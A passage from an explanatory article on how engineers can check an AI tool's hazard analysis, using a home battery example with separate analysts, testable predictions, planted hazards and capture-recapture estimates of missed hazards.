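It does not show that the tool finds the right hazards. For three ordinary systems (a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller), the tool listed an average of from 45 unsafe control actions per system with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. The extra 138 could be real dangers that GPT-4o missed, or the same dangers divided more finely. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that no safety engineer has independently scored the analyses.

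Their text-matching checks cannot settle the question, because they test a requirement's form more than its correctness. Suppose the tool wrote, for the home battery, "The monitor SHALL open the relay within 200 milliseconds when any cell exceeds 95°C." The sentence names who must act and gives a measurable limit, so it has the form the rules require, even though the limit should be below 60°C. Word matching also favors longer text. A longer description of the same tool, with no new components, raised the weaker pair's matches on the running rules from 3 to 8. When GPT-4o judged the same texts as a cross-check, its agreement with the word search was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

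### Separate work before the draft

The simplest way to avoid anchoring on the AI's list of hazards is to have a separate analyst finish a first list before seeing it. The analyst should still get the simulator's settings and the search logs at the start, because those are facts about the design.

*First Impressions* (2026) offers some support from a very different setting. Shoppers' opinions followed an AI summary of a product more closely when they read it before other users' reviews rather than after. The users' reviews were not more influential when read first.

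If the separate analyst is an AI, it needs the same protection. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI that assessed criticisms of scientific papers. The AI rated one concern as significant, then gave similar concerns the same rating with nearly identical reasoning, although experts consistently rated them lower. A maker could have the AI rate each hazard in a new conversation.

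In Siddique's model, a person who works first and then asks an AI for gaps finds 0.90 of the hazards, the best result of the four arrangements he compares. But that figure assumes the person has the full time. Siddique says time pressure affects the person's first phase, but his formula for this arrangement leaves it out. If managers cut the time as much as in the 0.68 example, the person alone finds $0.6 \times 0.85 = 0.51$ of the hazards, and the AI's suggestions raise that to only about 0.67. A maker who adopts this order of work to save time could lose the whole benefit.

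### Claims that a test can refute

Reviewers can also ask the AI to state its claims as predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) does this with explanations of language models' behaviour. The model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. One explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" had misled it. If so, neutral names should prevent the error, and Gemma made it in only 1 of 30 attempts when the parameters were called "a" and "b". Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of their system's explanations are compelling but probably partly wrong, so they rely on the measured results. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped another model predict such results.

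For the battery, the AI's analysis might claim that the controller reduces the current when a cell gets hot. An engineer can test this by warming one cell to 55°C with a heating pad, keeping the air in the box at 25°C and watching the current. The controller measures only the air temperature, so the current may well stay at 50 amps, which would show that the claim is false.

A correct prediction is good evidence for the AI's analysis only if reviewers would not have made it anyway. They can check this with Mayne and colleagues' measure, $G$, which is the share of reviewers' prediction errors that the analysis removes. Suppose reviewers predict the results of 100 tests and get 70 right without the analysis and 79 right with it. Then $G$ is $0.09/0.30$, or 30 per cent. If $G$ is close to zero, reviewers have learned nothing useful from the analysis about how the battery behaves in those tests.

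### Planted hazards

Testing the AI's claims does not reveal hazards it never mentioned. To measure omissions, an engineer can plant known hazards in a copy of the design and count how many appear in the AI's analysis of that copy. For the battery, these might be a fan that stops above 50°C or an air sensor moved next to the vent.

If the AI finds 7 of 10 planted hazards and 21 real ones, it seems to be finding 70 per cent, which suggests $21/0.7 = 30$ real hazards, 9 of them unfound. But with a sample of only ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent, so the number of real hazards could be between 23 and 60.

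The estimate is also too optimistic if the planted hazards are easier to find than the real ones. They probably are, because an engineer can plant only a hazard that somebody understands. For an untraceable design, failures already found by an automatic search may make a better test than planted hazards. The maker can withhold those failures from the AI and check whether its analysis includes them.

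### Estimating what both lists missed

Two separate lists also allow a capture-recapture estimate, the method for counting fish that gave a rough total for Shebl's hospital teams. Suppose the AI lists 20 hazards, a person lists 16, and 8 are on both lists. The person has found 8 of the AI's 20, or 40 per cent. If the person also found 40 per cent of all the hazards, the total is

$$\hat N = \frac{20 \times 16}{8} = 40.$$

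The two lists contain $20 + 16 - 8 = 28$ different hazards, so about 12 remain unfound.

Now suppose there are still 40 hazards, but a shared blind spot hides about 13 of them from both analysts. The AI's 20 and the person's 16 must then come from the other 27 or so, and they overlap more. With 12 hazards in common, the estimate is

$$\hat N = \frac{20 \times 16}{12} \approx 27.$$

| | 8 in common | 12 in common |
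|---|---|---|
| Different hazards found | 28 | 24 |
| Estimated total | 40 | 27 |
| Estimated number unfound | 12 | 3 |
| Actual number unfound, if there are 40 | 12 | 16 |

The blind spot made the analysis worse but the estimate more reassuring. The method correctly counted the hazards the analysts could see. A reviewer might even take the larger overlap as a sign that the two analysts had confirmed each other's work.

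False entries, by contrast, raise the estimate. If 5 of the AI's 20 hazards are not real and none of those 5 is on the person's list, removing them lowers the estimated total from 40 to 30. Reviewers should therefore confirm the entries before counting them. Small changes in the overlap can also change the estimate a lot, since 6 shared hazards would give a total of 53 and 10 would give 32.

Reviewers can look for a shared blind spot by planting a hazard where they suspect one. If the AI's simulator did not model ageing, they could add a part that becomes dangerous only after five years, such as a seal that slowly hardens. If neither analyst lists the hazard, reviewers should distrust a low estimate, however well the two lists agree.
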